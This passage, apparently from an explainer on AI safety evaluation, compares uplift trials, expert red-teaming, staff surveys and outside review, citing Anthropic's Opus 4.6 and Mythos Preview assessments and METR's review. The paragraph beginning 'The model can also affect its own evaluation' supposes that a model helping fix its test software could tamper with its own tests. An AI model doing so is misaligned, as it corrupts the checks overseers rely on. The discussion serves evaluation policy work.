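Uplift trials, expert red-teaming, staff surveys and outside review aren't limited by the maximum score on a fixed set of questions. They are slower than benchmarks, and the people involved can be wrong in ways that a larger sample won't fix.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Days of work, plus recruitment and grading | High | Outside graders, but usually the developer's trial |
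| Expert red-teaming | About a week in one government exercise | High | Outside experts, but often the developer's summary |
| Staff survey | Quick | Low | None |
| Outside review | About seven weeks for METR's review | Moderate | Highest, if the reviewer is free to publish |

An uplift trial comes closest to the usual threat because it can detect whether a model helps people with a task it couldn't finish alone. But the 12 people who used Mythos Preview in Anthropic's virology trial had up to 192 hours in total, not including the control group's or graders' time. A developer can't easily repeat that for every new version, and would still get only 12 results each time. Uplift trials are best kept for models that are a large step forward, and for checking whether a quicker test predicts the trials' results.

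Red-teaming can reveal routes that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other government partners spent a week testing Opus 4.6. Officials may also know things about weapons that a company doesn't. Anthropic acknowledged that restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attack and what they would need. The drawback is secrecy. The US nuclear security agency, for example, gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance from its tests, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

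A staff survey is easy enough to run for every release, and employees know the model's faults from daily work, but they also work for the company that wants to release it. Anonymous answers, a full range of probabilities and a threshold fixed in advance would make a survey more useful, though it would still be better for flagging a possible problem than for clearing a model. The company should investigate if several employees independently think that a model can replace a colleague, but if nobody thinks so, they may just not have found the right way to use it.

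The model can also affect its own evaluation. Anthropic was under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with dangerous goals could tamper with the tests, but it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant. Human trials are less exposed to tampering, unless the same model helps to grade them.

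Outside review is the only one of these methods that checks the whole argument. METR's objection to the survey's answer options, for example, would have applied regardless of how many employees took part. But METR began its formal review on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 was public, and delivered it on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. For an outside review to affect a release, the reviewer would need access weeks earlier and the freedom to publish an unfavourable verdict.
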